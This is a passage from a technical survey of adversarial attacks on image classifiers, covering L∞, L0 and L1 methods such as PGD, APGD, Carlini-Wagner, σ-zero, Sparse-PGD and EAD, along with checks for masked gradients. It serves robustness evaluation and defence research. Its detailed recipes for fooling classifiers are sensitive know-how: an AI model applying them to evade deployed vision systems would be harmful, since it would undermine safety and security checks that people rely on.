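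The gap between FGSM and PGD can be much larger for a network trained on FGSM examples. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that such training cut the FGSM error rate on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at large budgets learn to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and have no robustness against PGD. The 17.9% error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a network would perform against iterated attacks. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations.

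### What random restarts showed

An iterated attack can still stop at a local maximum, a point where no small change raises the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers.

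The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues concluded that the loss has many separate maxima of similar height, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better ones than PGD does.

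Restarts can still help when they reach similar losses, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the label changes. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, 40 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of their MNIST network to 93.2% with one start and 90.4% with twenty. With 100 steps and twenty starts, accuracy fell to 89.3%.

Later tests mostly support the conjecture for networks trained on PGD examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested the CIFAR-10 network from the same project with four attacks. Counting an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeded lowered the reported robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. On the MNIST network, the most successful method was Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It left 88.56% of images correctly classified, compared with 90.57%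 for the gradient attacks closest to PGD.

The restart experiment can't detect a fault that affects every run. All 100,000 runs used the cross-entropy loss, so if that loss gave no useful gradient anywhere near an image, the runs would all end at similarly low loss values.

### Carlini and Wagner's threshold

To find the smallest L∞ perturbation, Carlini and Wagner first tried their L2 method with the L∞ norm as the length term, minimising ‖δ‖∞ + c · f(x + δ), where f measures how far the image is from getting the target label. This worked very badly because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. If one entry is 0.50 and another is 0.49, the length term reduces only the first. Meanwhile, f may increase the second to 0.51, and on the next step the two entries swap roles. The search moves back and forth like this with almost no progress.

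Their solution was to penalise every entry above a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

(The formula in their paper leaves out the absolute value, but without it the penalty would not limit pixels that get darker.) With τ at 0.45, the term now pushes down both the 0.50 and the 0.49, and leaves smaller entries alone. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start with τ = 1 and a very small c.
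2. Minimise the sum. If the image does not get the target label, double c and try again.
3. If every entry is below τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and continue from the current solution. Otherwise, stop.

About 20 reductions bring τ down to 0.12, near the distances they found on MNIST, and about 45 bring it below 0.009, which is typical of CIFAR-10.

The table gives the mean L∞ distance for a random target label, with the success rate in brackets. For both versions of FGSM, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image.

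| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.010 (99%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

One step of FGSM usually can't reach a chosen label on ImageNet at any ε. Carlini and Wagner's threshold attack has a much smaller advantage over iterated FGSM than over the one-step version, and it took about ten times as long as iterated FGSM. For the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM did better, with a mean distance of 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones. On ImageNet, part of their attack's advantage may come from the fixed step of 1/256 that they gave iterated FGSM, which is about two-thirds of the distance their own attack needed.

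The ImageNet distances are close to the smallest change an image file can store, 1/255 or about 0.004. Carlini and Wagner report that they could make the Inception v3 classifier assign any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, but their averages support a weaker claim. The mean distance was 0.004, or about one step, for causing any error, 0.006 for a random target label, and 0.01 for the hardest target they tried. Many images therefore needed changes of two or three steps to get a particular label, though no one would see changes that small.

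### APGD

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and Croce and Hein found that this choice strongly affects the result. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations, so an attack with 1,000 iterations may be barely stronger than a much shorter one. Their attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

APGD starts with a step of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each iteration has two parts:

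1. Take a signed gradient step and project the result onto the budget and the box.
2. Move three-quarters of the way to that point, add a quarter of the previous iteration's movement, and project again. This momentum term keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

APGD can halve its step size at set checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The long first period lets the attack explore the whole budget, and the shorter ones refine the result.

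Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy loss, whose gradients can vanish. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss scales the logit gap in the same way as ALMA:

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive once the prediction is wrong.

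The targeted version replaces the highest other logit with the target's logit. With the original denominator, if the target were the third-highest class, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would stay at −1, with no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore subtract the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator. They run this version against the nine most likely wrong labels.

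They compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. The table gives mean robust accuracy for APGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit gap | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered robust accuracy by four to five points, and changing the step rule lowered it by one to two. The plain logit gap did nearly as well as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

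### APGDmin

APGD works at one budget, so a robustness curve requires a separate run for each point. APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead finds a small perturbation for each image in one run. It keeps APGD's gradient steps and changes the radius as it goes:

- The first radius is the same dual-norm estimate of the distance to the boundary that FMN uses, which for an L∞ attack takes the L1 norm of the gradient.
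- The radius then shrinks after a success and grows otherwise, again as in FMN.
- The step size changes in proportion to the radius, so halving the radius also halves the step.
- At checkpoints, the attack can halve the step and return to the best adversarial example.

Scionis and colleagues' 12,000-query L∞ ensemble uses 7,500 queries for APGDmin, divided between the cross-entropy and DLR losses. The rest go to FMN and the primal-dual method PDPGD.

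The ensemble improves little on existing L∞ tests. Over the whole robustness curve, it matched or beat AutoAttack, which contains the original APGD, on 10 of 13 models not used in the selection. At the usual budgets it did so on only 5, and the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was 0.2 points lower on average. Scionis and colleagues suggest that L∞ attacks are already close to their limit because researchers have worked on this norm the most. The main benefit of APGDmin is therefore that it produces a full curve without repeated runs.

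### What the perturbations look like

L∞ attacks typically change almost every pixel, most of them by nearly the full budget. FGSM moves every entry with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, except where clipping to the valid range prevents it. In an iterated attack, an entry whose gradient keeps the same sign soon reaches ε or −ε and stays there. The entries that end up in between are mostly close to black or white or have gradients that change sign during the run. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, changes tend to end up just below τ because the attack penalizes only changes larger than τ.

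People usually see the result as faint noise over the whole image, including areas such as a plain sky. The pattern rarely resembles the new label. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people could not readily connect the best perturbation for the classifier of 3s and 7s with the difference between the two digits. The noise can be visible when the budget is large. Some of Carlini and Wagner's L∞ changes to digits were noticeable, and the most noticeable one caused a 7 to be classified as a 6.

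### Signs of masked gradients

A model has masked gradients if its gradients do not lead an attack to errors that exist within the perturbation budget. The attack then fails, and the model looks more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists several signs of masked gradients. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checks for them in a defended model and finds none. The percentages in the table are that model's accuracy under attack.

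| Check | Sign of masking | Result for the 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| One step against many | One step causes more errors | 76.31% after 1 step, 43.65% after 20 |
| Images made to fool another model | They cause more errors than a direct attack | 59.17%, against 43.65% for the direct attack |
| Budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 | Accuracy stops falling | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49%, 0% |
| Budget covering the whole pixel range | Accuracy stays above zero | 0% |
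| 100 random points within the budget | They reveal errors that PGD missed | No errors found |

An iterated attack can do anything that a one-step attack can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. This comparison is only fair if the single step covers the whole budget, because a short step would do badly on any model. Comparing the attack with random points is a weak check, since random noise rarely fools even undefended networks.

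The check with a huge budget works because a budget of 1 allows any image, so a working attack must always succeed. At 0.5, the attacker can already turn every image into the same grey square. A classifier gives that square only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues point out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, based on FGSM alone. That accuracy is above the 10% limit, so the attack must have failed.

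Croce and Hein's results show how much masking can distort a score. The table compares Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with defences by Kim and Wang (2020), Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020), at budgets of about 8/255.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
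| Kim and Wang | 91.51% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 61.30% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% |

In the last two rows, Square Attack does far better than APGD with cross-entropy, which is a clear sign of masking. Croce and Hein traced the problem in Atzmon and colleagues' model to the size of its logits. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

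The problem with Kim and Wang's defence is harder to detect. Square Attack does worse than APGD with cross-entropy, as expected when gradients aren't masked, but the targeted DLR loss still lowers robust accuracy by another 20 points. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes how this can happen. A loss such as the logit gap has one term for the correct class and one for a competing class. If one term's gradient is much larger, it can push the attack in a poor direction even though neither gradient has vanished. In the paper, the usual checks on four defences with this problem found no clear sign of masking. On one of them, as expected in a sound test, PGD succeeded on more images than FGSM (40.14% against 27.29%), and an attack with an unlimited budget succeeded on all of them.

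A model that passes the checks may therefore be less robust than it looks. An evaluator should also attack it with at least two losses and several target labels, and count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

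## Finding L0 perturbations

An L0 attack has to choose which pixels to change and what values to give them. The L0 count has no useful gradient to guide these choices, because changing a pixel by any amount adds exactly 1 to the count. There are also too many sets of pixels to try them all, so L0 attacks try only a tiny share of them and differ mainly in how they choose which ones to try.

### Adding pixels

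The attack that Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2015 is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It starts from the original image and adds changed pixels until the network gives the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. Carlini and Wagner summarise each round roughly as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of every logit with respect to every pixel.
2. For each pair of pixels, find α, the rate at which the target's logit rises as both pixels increase, and β, the rate at which the sum of all the other logits rises.
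3. Score the pair −α · β if α is positive and β is negative, and zero otherwise.
4. Set the two pixels with the highest score to an extreme value.

A pair with α = 3 and β = −2 scores 6. A pair with α = 5 and β = 1 scores zero, because it also raises the other logits overall. This rule is weak because β includes classes that have no chance of being predicted. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA does not change that pixel, although the least likely class is no obstacle. Defensive distillation makes this problem worse by inflating all the logits, which helps explain why JSMA fails on distilled networks.

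Scoring pairs is also slow. A digit image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, but a 299 × 299 colour image has about 36 billion pairs of channel values. Carlini and Wagner therefore could not run JSMA on ImageNet, and JSMA succeeded far less often when it scored single pixels instead.

Sheatsley and colleagues built 192 L0 attacks from interchangeable parts of well-known attacks and compared them on MNIST. Their version of JSMA ranked about thirtieth. It had to change 17% of the pixels to push the classifier's accuracy below 1%, while the best attack needed 10%. Replacing JSMA's score with DeepFool's distance estimate, or with the plain gradient, almost always gave better results. The score therefore seems to be a bigger weakness than adding pixels greedily.

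### Removing pixels

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel free to change and freezes them one at a time:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free. Start with a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the change contributes to the wrong label.
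3. Restore the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it.
4. Repeat from the current solution until the L2 attack fails, then return the last success.

(Read literally, their formula would freeze the pixel that contributes most, because a helpful change makes the product negative. Their explanation makes the intention clear.)

In the four-pixel example with the box constraint, the L2 solution is (−0.2, 0.133, −0.067, −0.067), and the four changes lower the score by 0.8, 0.267, 0.067 and 0.067. The L0 attack freezes the last two pixels one at a time, after which the L2 attack finds (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0). Without the second pixel, the first could lower the score by only 0.8 of the required 1.2, so the attack stops at two pixels, which is the true minimum here. In a deep network, the attack may stop at a set it can't shrink further even though a different, smaller set exists.

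Step 2 matters because a small change to an influential pixel can be worth keeping. When Carlini and Wagner froze the pixel with the smallest change instead, the L0 size was 1.5 times as large.

The table gives the mean L0 size for both attacks. JSMA can use either the logits or the probabilities.

| Target label | Carlini and Wagner | JSMA, logits | JSMA, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
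| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 5.9 | 20 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 24 | 150 | 240 |

Almost every attack in the table succeeded on every image, so failures do not distort the means. The CIFAR-10 rows are harder to interpret because Carlini and Wagner say they compare the attacks by both pixels and colour channels, but they report only one number for each. The MNIST rows are unambiguous because the digits are greyscale, so both counts are the same.

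On ImageNet, their attack changed 48 pixels on average to cause any error, 410 to reach a random target and 5,200 to reach the least likely label. Each image has 89,401 pixels, so even 5,200 is under 6% of the total.

Carlini and Wagner also started from a completely black image and used their attack to make the classifier label it as each digit. Papernot and colleagues had done this with JSMA and reported that people could clearly recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack needed fewer pixels, and none of the resulting digits were recognisable.

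### Searching without gradients

The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) classes it as an evolutionary search. The attack keeps a population of candidates, each specifying the pixel's row, column and new red, green and blue values. For each candidate, it creates a new one by adding part of the difference between two random candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces the original if it makes the classifier less confident in the correct label than the original does. As the candidates become more alike, the differences between them shrink, so the search narrows without a step-size setting.

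A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. If each channel can only be 0 or 1, there are 8,192, few enough for an evaluator to try them all. Changing two pixels under the same restriction raises the number to about 34 million.

Sparse-RS uses random search for larger budgets. It starts with k pixels set to random extreme colours. In each round it swaps some of them for other random pixels and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. The share of pixels it swaps starts at 80% and shrinks during the run. Like the one-pixel attack, Sparse-RS still works when a model's gradients are misleading, but it makes many unnecessary queries when the gradients are useful.

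### Keeping the k largest changes

Croce and Hein's PGD₀, from 2019, is projected gradient descent with an L0 budget of k pixels. After each gradient step, it keeps the changes to k pixels and restores the rest to their original values. To find the nearest perturbation that meets the budget and keeps pixel values within the allowed range, an attack can compare the squared error from dropping each pixel's change with the squared error from clipping it to that range. It then keeps the clipped changes to the k pixels where clipping reduces the error most.

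Even this exact projection doesn't fix the earlier problem of a one-pixel attack staying on its initial pixel. In that example, the gradient step would change the second pixel by 0.7, though it can change by only 0.5, and the first by −0.4. Keeping the second pixel's change reduces the squared projection distance by 0.7² − 0.2² = 0.45, while keeping the first's reduces it by only 0.4² = 0.16, so the attack still keeps the second pixel.

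*Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced an attack of the same name that chooses which pixels to change separately from how much to change them. It stores a value and a score for each pixel. In each round, the attack applies the values of the k highest-scoring pixels, then updates the values and scores with gradient steps. A pixel can therefore drop out when its score falls, even if its change is large. If the attack stops making progress, it draws new scores at random.

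Sparse-PGD has two versions. One uses the projected gradient and updates values only at the chosen pixels. The other uses the unprojected gradient and updates the remaining pixels too, so that they have useful values if the attack selects them later. The method can choose whole groups of pixels in the same way. Its developers wanted an attack fast enough for training models against sparse perturbations, because earlier attacks either couldn't control the L0 size or took too long.

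### Smoothing the count

σ-zero, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, is a minimum-norm attack. It replaces the L0 count with a smooth approximation:

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With their setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The approximation has a gradient, which pushes small changes towards zero. The push is strongest for changes of about 0.018 and nearly 300 times weaker at 0.3, so the attack can remove small changes while keeping a few large ones.

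The attack minimises this count, divided by the number of entries, plus a loss. While the label is correct, the loss is the logit gap plus 1. Once the label is wrong, it is zero. The scaled count never exceeds 1, so any successful perturbation has a lower total than any failed one. This removes the need to search for a constant c as Carlini and Wagner do. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the total and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
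2. Take a step of size η, which starts at 1, and clip to the box.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ by 0.01η if the label is wrong, and lower it by the same amount otherwise.
5. Reduce η and save the perturbation if it is the sparsest success so far.

Step 3 is essential. When Cinà and colleagues left it out, the attack made small changes to every entry, because the smooth count can get close to zero while the changes are still nonzero. The threshold also prevents the attack from using some pixels. While τ is 0.3, the attack can't use a pixel that is within 0.3 of its limit in the direction it needs to move, because step 3 erases any change that small.

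The table compares σ-zero with FMN and with Brendel and Bethge's attack, which starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Each entry gives the median number of changed channel values, with the mean time per image in brackets.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained model | CIFAR-10, L1-trained model | ImageNet, undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 26 (0.59 s) | 52 (0.24 s) | 12 (0.73 s) |
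| Brendel and Bethge | 16 (4.68 s) | 34 (5.28 s) | 7 (232 s) |
| σ-zero | 11 (0.73 s) | 32 (0.43 s) | 5 (1.18 s) |

σ-zero's lead over Brendel and Bethge's attack is small on the L1-trained model, but it runs about twelve times as fast there and nearly 200 times as fast on ImageNet. The median of 11 also bears on the one-pixel attack. One pixel has only three channel values, so changing one pixel probably can't fool the L∞-trained model on most images.

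Cinà and colleagues then compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks, using 1,000 steps for the gradient attacks and 2,000 for Sparse-RS, which makes no backward passes. The table gives percentage success rates at a budget of 24 channel values for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, with the better of the two versions shown for Sparse-PGD.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | CIFAR-10, second L1-trained model | ImageNet, L∞-trained |
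|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 38.2 | 34.4 | – |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5 | 49.4 | 45.9 |
| Sparse-PGD | 66.4 | 55.9 | 66.3 |
| σ-zero | 77.1 | 55.7 | 78.8 |

The paper reports that only Sparse-PGD beat σ-zero, and only on the model in the middle column, where the margin was small. But in the paper's own results, Sparse-RS also slightly beat σ-zero on an MNIST model, succeeding on 98.92% of images at a budget of 24, compared with 98.11% for σ-zero.

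### Using the gradient only to suggest changes

AutoAttack has no L0 version, but the Sparse-PGD project built a similar ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, and it counts an image as robust only if all three fail. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows why the ensemble needs different attacks. On two CIFAR-10 models trained against Sparse-PGD, Sparse-PGD failed on 75% to 84% of the images, while Sparse-RS failed on 35% to 61%. On an ImageNet model with a budget of 50 pixels, Sparse-RS failed on 40.3% of the images and Sparse-PGD on 30.5%.

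Sparse-PGD can fail because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of changes across a pixel's whole range. In the earlier example, where the score is 1.2 − 4t + 5t², the gradient at t = 0 predicts that lowering the pixel by 1 will reduce the score by 4, but the score rises by 1. The paper measured this error by adding single pixels to partly finished attacks. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet models. It was negative on both ImageNet models trained against Sparse-PGD, so the gradient tended to point the attack in the wrong direction on those models.

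Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even one that makes the attack worse. This can make the search much slower when the gradient carries no information, as a simple model from the paper shows. Suppose that 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack that can change 20 pixels needs at least ten of them to succeed. A blind search that accepts every new set of pixels succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

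The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose swaps but accepts a swap only if the loss improves:

1. Choose pixels to restore, strongly favouring those whose current changes appear to contribute least.
2. Choose new pixels, weakly favouring those with the largest predicted effect.
3. Set each channel of a new pixel to 0 or 1, whichever the sign of the gradient favours.
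4. Keep the swap if the loss improves. Otherwise, try other pixels before proposing these again.

The first two steps use the gradient differently because it ranks pixels that have already been changed more accurately than candidates for new changes. On four robust ImageNet models, its ranking of changed pixels had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with their true contributions, compared with at most 0.12 for candidate pixels.

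GRS was tested in 18 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 17 of them, it did at least as well as the best single attack in the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble, and the model's robust accuracy under GRS was lower than under the full ensemble or within one point of it. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings. A run uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while the ensemble uses up to 70,000. Accepting every swap, rather than applying the acceptance rule, raised GRS's failure rate by 9 to 29 percentage points, so the rule accounts for much of its strength.

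### Pixels or channels

The same paper found that σ-zero and PGD₀ were much weaker than sparse-AutoAttack. On robust CIFAR-10 models, they failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images. This seems to contradict Cinà and colleagues, who found that σ-zero usually beat each of the individual attacks in sparse-AutoAttack.

The unit of counting is probably part of the explanation. Cinà and colleagues count channel values, while the count in the 2026 paper is in pixels, so changing a pixel's second and third colour values does not add to it. Minimising the number of changed channel values does not favour putting them in the same pixel, and 24 changed values may be spread over anything from 8 to 24 pixels. The tests also differ in that the attacks in the 2026 paper ran for longer, and single attacks were compared with the combined result of three. An evaluator should therefore not treat σ-zero as the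 strongest attack when the budget is in pixels.

An evaluator can still relate scores that count pixels to scores that count channel values. In an RGB image, a budget of 24 channel values allows every perturbation of 8 pixels, and a budget of 24 pixels allows every perturbation of 24 channel values. A model's true robust accuracy at 24 channel values therefore lies between its true accuracy at 24 pixels and at 8 pixels.

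Tiny leftover changes can also affect a comparison between attacks. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* compared an L1 attack with one for a norm very close to L1. The L1 attack's perturbations were sparser by a measure that largely ignores tiny changes, but less sparse on most models by the strict L0 count. Before reporting an L0 size, an evaluator should round the image to 8-bit values so that changes too small to store do not count.

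### Random restarts

Random restarts help L∞ attacks escape poor local solutions, but they can ruin an L0 attack. Sheatsley and colleagues began some of their attacks by adding random noise to the whole image, which used most of the L0 budget. Each later step changed only the entry with the largest gradient, so the attacks could not efficiently undo the noise. These were among their worst L0 attacks.

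The problem comes from the dense noise rather than from using several starting points. Scionis and colleagues drew random starts from within the norm's budget and gave them to attacks that can set entries back to zero. Their selection procedure allocated 4,400 of the L0 ensemble's 12,000 queries to σ-zero restarts, more than to any other part, and another 3,200 to σ-zero runs aimed at particular wrong labels.

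On 13 models held out of the selection, the ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8%, where 100% means matching the best results from all the attacks in the pool. The lowest score was on a model trained against sparse attacks, where the ensemble had scored only 92.5% with 4,000 queries. The pool contained σ-zero, FMN and PDPGD but neither Sparse-RS nor Sparse-PGD, so attacks outside the pool might still do better, even where the ensemble scores near 100%.

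### Limiting how far each pixel moves

An L0 budget limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so many attacks push the chosen pixels to black, white or a pure colour. JSMA, Sparse-RS and GRS do this by design. These changes leave scattered dots that people often notice. Carlini and Wagner found that their L0 changes to digits were visible, and the worst case was again the 7 labelled as a 6.

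Some attacks therefore limit both how many pixels change and how much each one can change. The four-pixel linear classifier, without the box constraint, shows the trade-off between the two. Its weights are (4, −2, 1, 1), and the attacker has to lower the score by 1.2.

| Pixels changed | Smallest workable limit on each change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.15 |

Adding the second pixel lowers the limit by a third, but adding the last two lowers it much less because they have less influence. When the attacker changes all four pixels, the result is the L∞ solution again.

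Several attacks for deep networks combine the two limits. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) describes SAIF, which uses the Frank–Wolfe method to optimise a soft mask and a perturbation together. An L1 limit on the mask, used in place of an L0 limit, controls how many pixels change, and an L∞ limit on the perturbation controls how much they change. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents ATOS, which, like σ-zero, minimises a smoothed count. It can count single values, pixels or groups of pixels, and the user can control how much each pixel changes.

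Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack*, start instead from a small L2 perturbation and prune it. Their attack uses only the predicted label. It repeatedly resets a random selection of entries and checks whether the label is still wrong, to find which entries are not needed to keep it wrong. It then resets as many of those as possible.

On MNIST, this left 47% of the 784 pixels untouched, so the attack still changed about 415. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed only 16 on average for a random target, but it could change each pixel by any amount and had full access to the network. The difference therefore overstates how many more pixels an attack must change when each change has to be small. To measure that number, an evaluator would have to run the same attack on the same model with several limits on how far each pixel may move.

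## Finding L1 perturbations, and norms between L1 and L2

L1 attacks avoid the main difficulty of L0 attacks because the L1 norm has a slope that an attack can follow. Minimising the L1 norm also tends to leave most pixels unchanged. Reducing a pixel's change from 0.5 to 0.49 lowers the L1 norm by 0.01, and so does reducing it from 0.01 to zero. The same two reductions lower the squared L2 norm by 0.0099 and 0.0001. Eliminating a small change therefore helps an L1 attack as much as shrinking a large change by the same amount, but it barely helps an L2 attack.

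L1 still doesn't count pixels. If two pixels have equal influence, changing one by 0.3 or both by 0.15 gives the same L1 norm, so the norm doesn't favor the sparser change. The box constraint also forces L1 attacks to use more pixels. Without the box, the best step against a linear classifier under an L1 budget changes only one entry. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, derived the best step with the box, which takes the entries in order of influence and moves each one to its limit until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an entry can move by 0.5 on average, so the step changes slightly more than 2ε entries, or about 25 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image at the customary budget of 12.

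### EAD and its shrinkage step

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Their elastic-net attack minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where f is Carlini and Wagner's logit gap and β is the weight of the L1 term. With β = 0, the objective is the same as theirs.

The L1 term has a corner at zero, so ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across zero instead of stopping there. EAD handles this term separately. Each round does the following:

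1. Take a gradient step on the other two terms.
2. Set every entry of δ with magnitude β or less to zero, and reduce the magnitude of all the others by β.
3. Clip to the box.
4. Add momentum from the previous round.

With β = 0.05, for example, the second step turns (−0.25, 0.12, −0.03, −0.03) into (−0.2, 0.07, 0, 0). This is soft thresholding again, but the amount subtracted is fixed in advance instead of chosen to meet a budget.

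EAD runs 1,000 rounds for each of nine values of c, then keeps the successful perturbation with either the smallest L1 norm or the smallest elastic-net sum, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². The table gives mean perturbation sizes for a random target label, with β = 0.001. All three attacks succeeded on every image.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: L1 | L2 | L∞ | ImageNet: L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
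| EAD, smallest elastic-net sum | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 69 | 1.56 | 0.24 |
| EAD, smallest L1 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 41 | 1.60 | 0.29 |

On ImageNet, EAD cuts the L1 size by more than 80% but increases the largest change to any entry almost tenfold. Chen and colleagues also report L1 sizes 47% to 87% below those of an earlier iterated L1 attack. The earlier attack was a weak baseline because it stepped along the whole gradient, as an L2 attack does, and so changed nearly every entry.

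*EAD: Elastic-Net Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Examples* argues that Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable doesn't work with an L1 term. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the mean L1 size from 22.6 to 13.6 for EAD, but only from 22.5 to 22.3 with the tanh variable. However, the same β weights the L1 term more heavily in EAD. The standard shrinkage method subtracts β times the step size, while EAD subtracts β itself. EAD's step size starts at 0.01, so its L1 term has at least 100 times the weight that the formula suggests. Adjusting for this nearly removes the difference for the easiest wrong label. The L1 size is then 12.8 for EAD with β = 0.0001 and 13.0 for the tanh version with β = 0.01, so the tanh version may mostly have needed a larger β.

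EAD's perturbations also transferred well between networks. Chen and colleagues required the target class's logit to exceed all others by a margin, which makes an adversarial example more likely to fool other models. Examples built on an undefended MNIST network fooled a defensively distilled one almost 99% of the time, while Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 88% at best.

### SLIDE

EAD computes about 9,000 gradients per image, which is too slow for adversarial training. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, looked for a faster attack based on PGD. The standard L1 step changes only the entry with the largest gradient, so PGD needs at least 25 steps to change 25 entries. Their attack, SLIDE, changes many at once:

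1. Compute the gradient, ignoring any entry that is already at its limit in the direction it would move.
2. Select the entries with the largest gradients, such as the top 1%.
3. Change all of them by the same amount, with signs taken from the gradient, so that the changes add up to the step size.
4. Project the result onto the L1 budget.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the top 1% is about 31 entries. An appendix to *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* reports that SLIDE, with a suitable share of entries, did far better than PGD with the one-entry step and better than an earlier Frank–Wolfe attack. Croce and Hein later found that 1% worked best on average for CIFAR-10 classifiers, but that the best share differed between them. An evaluator who keeps the default may therefore overestimate the robustness of some models.

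### Primal-dual attacks

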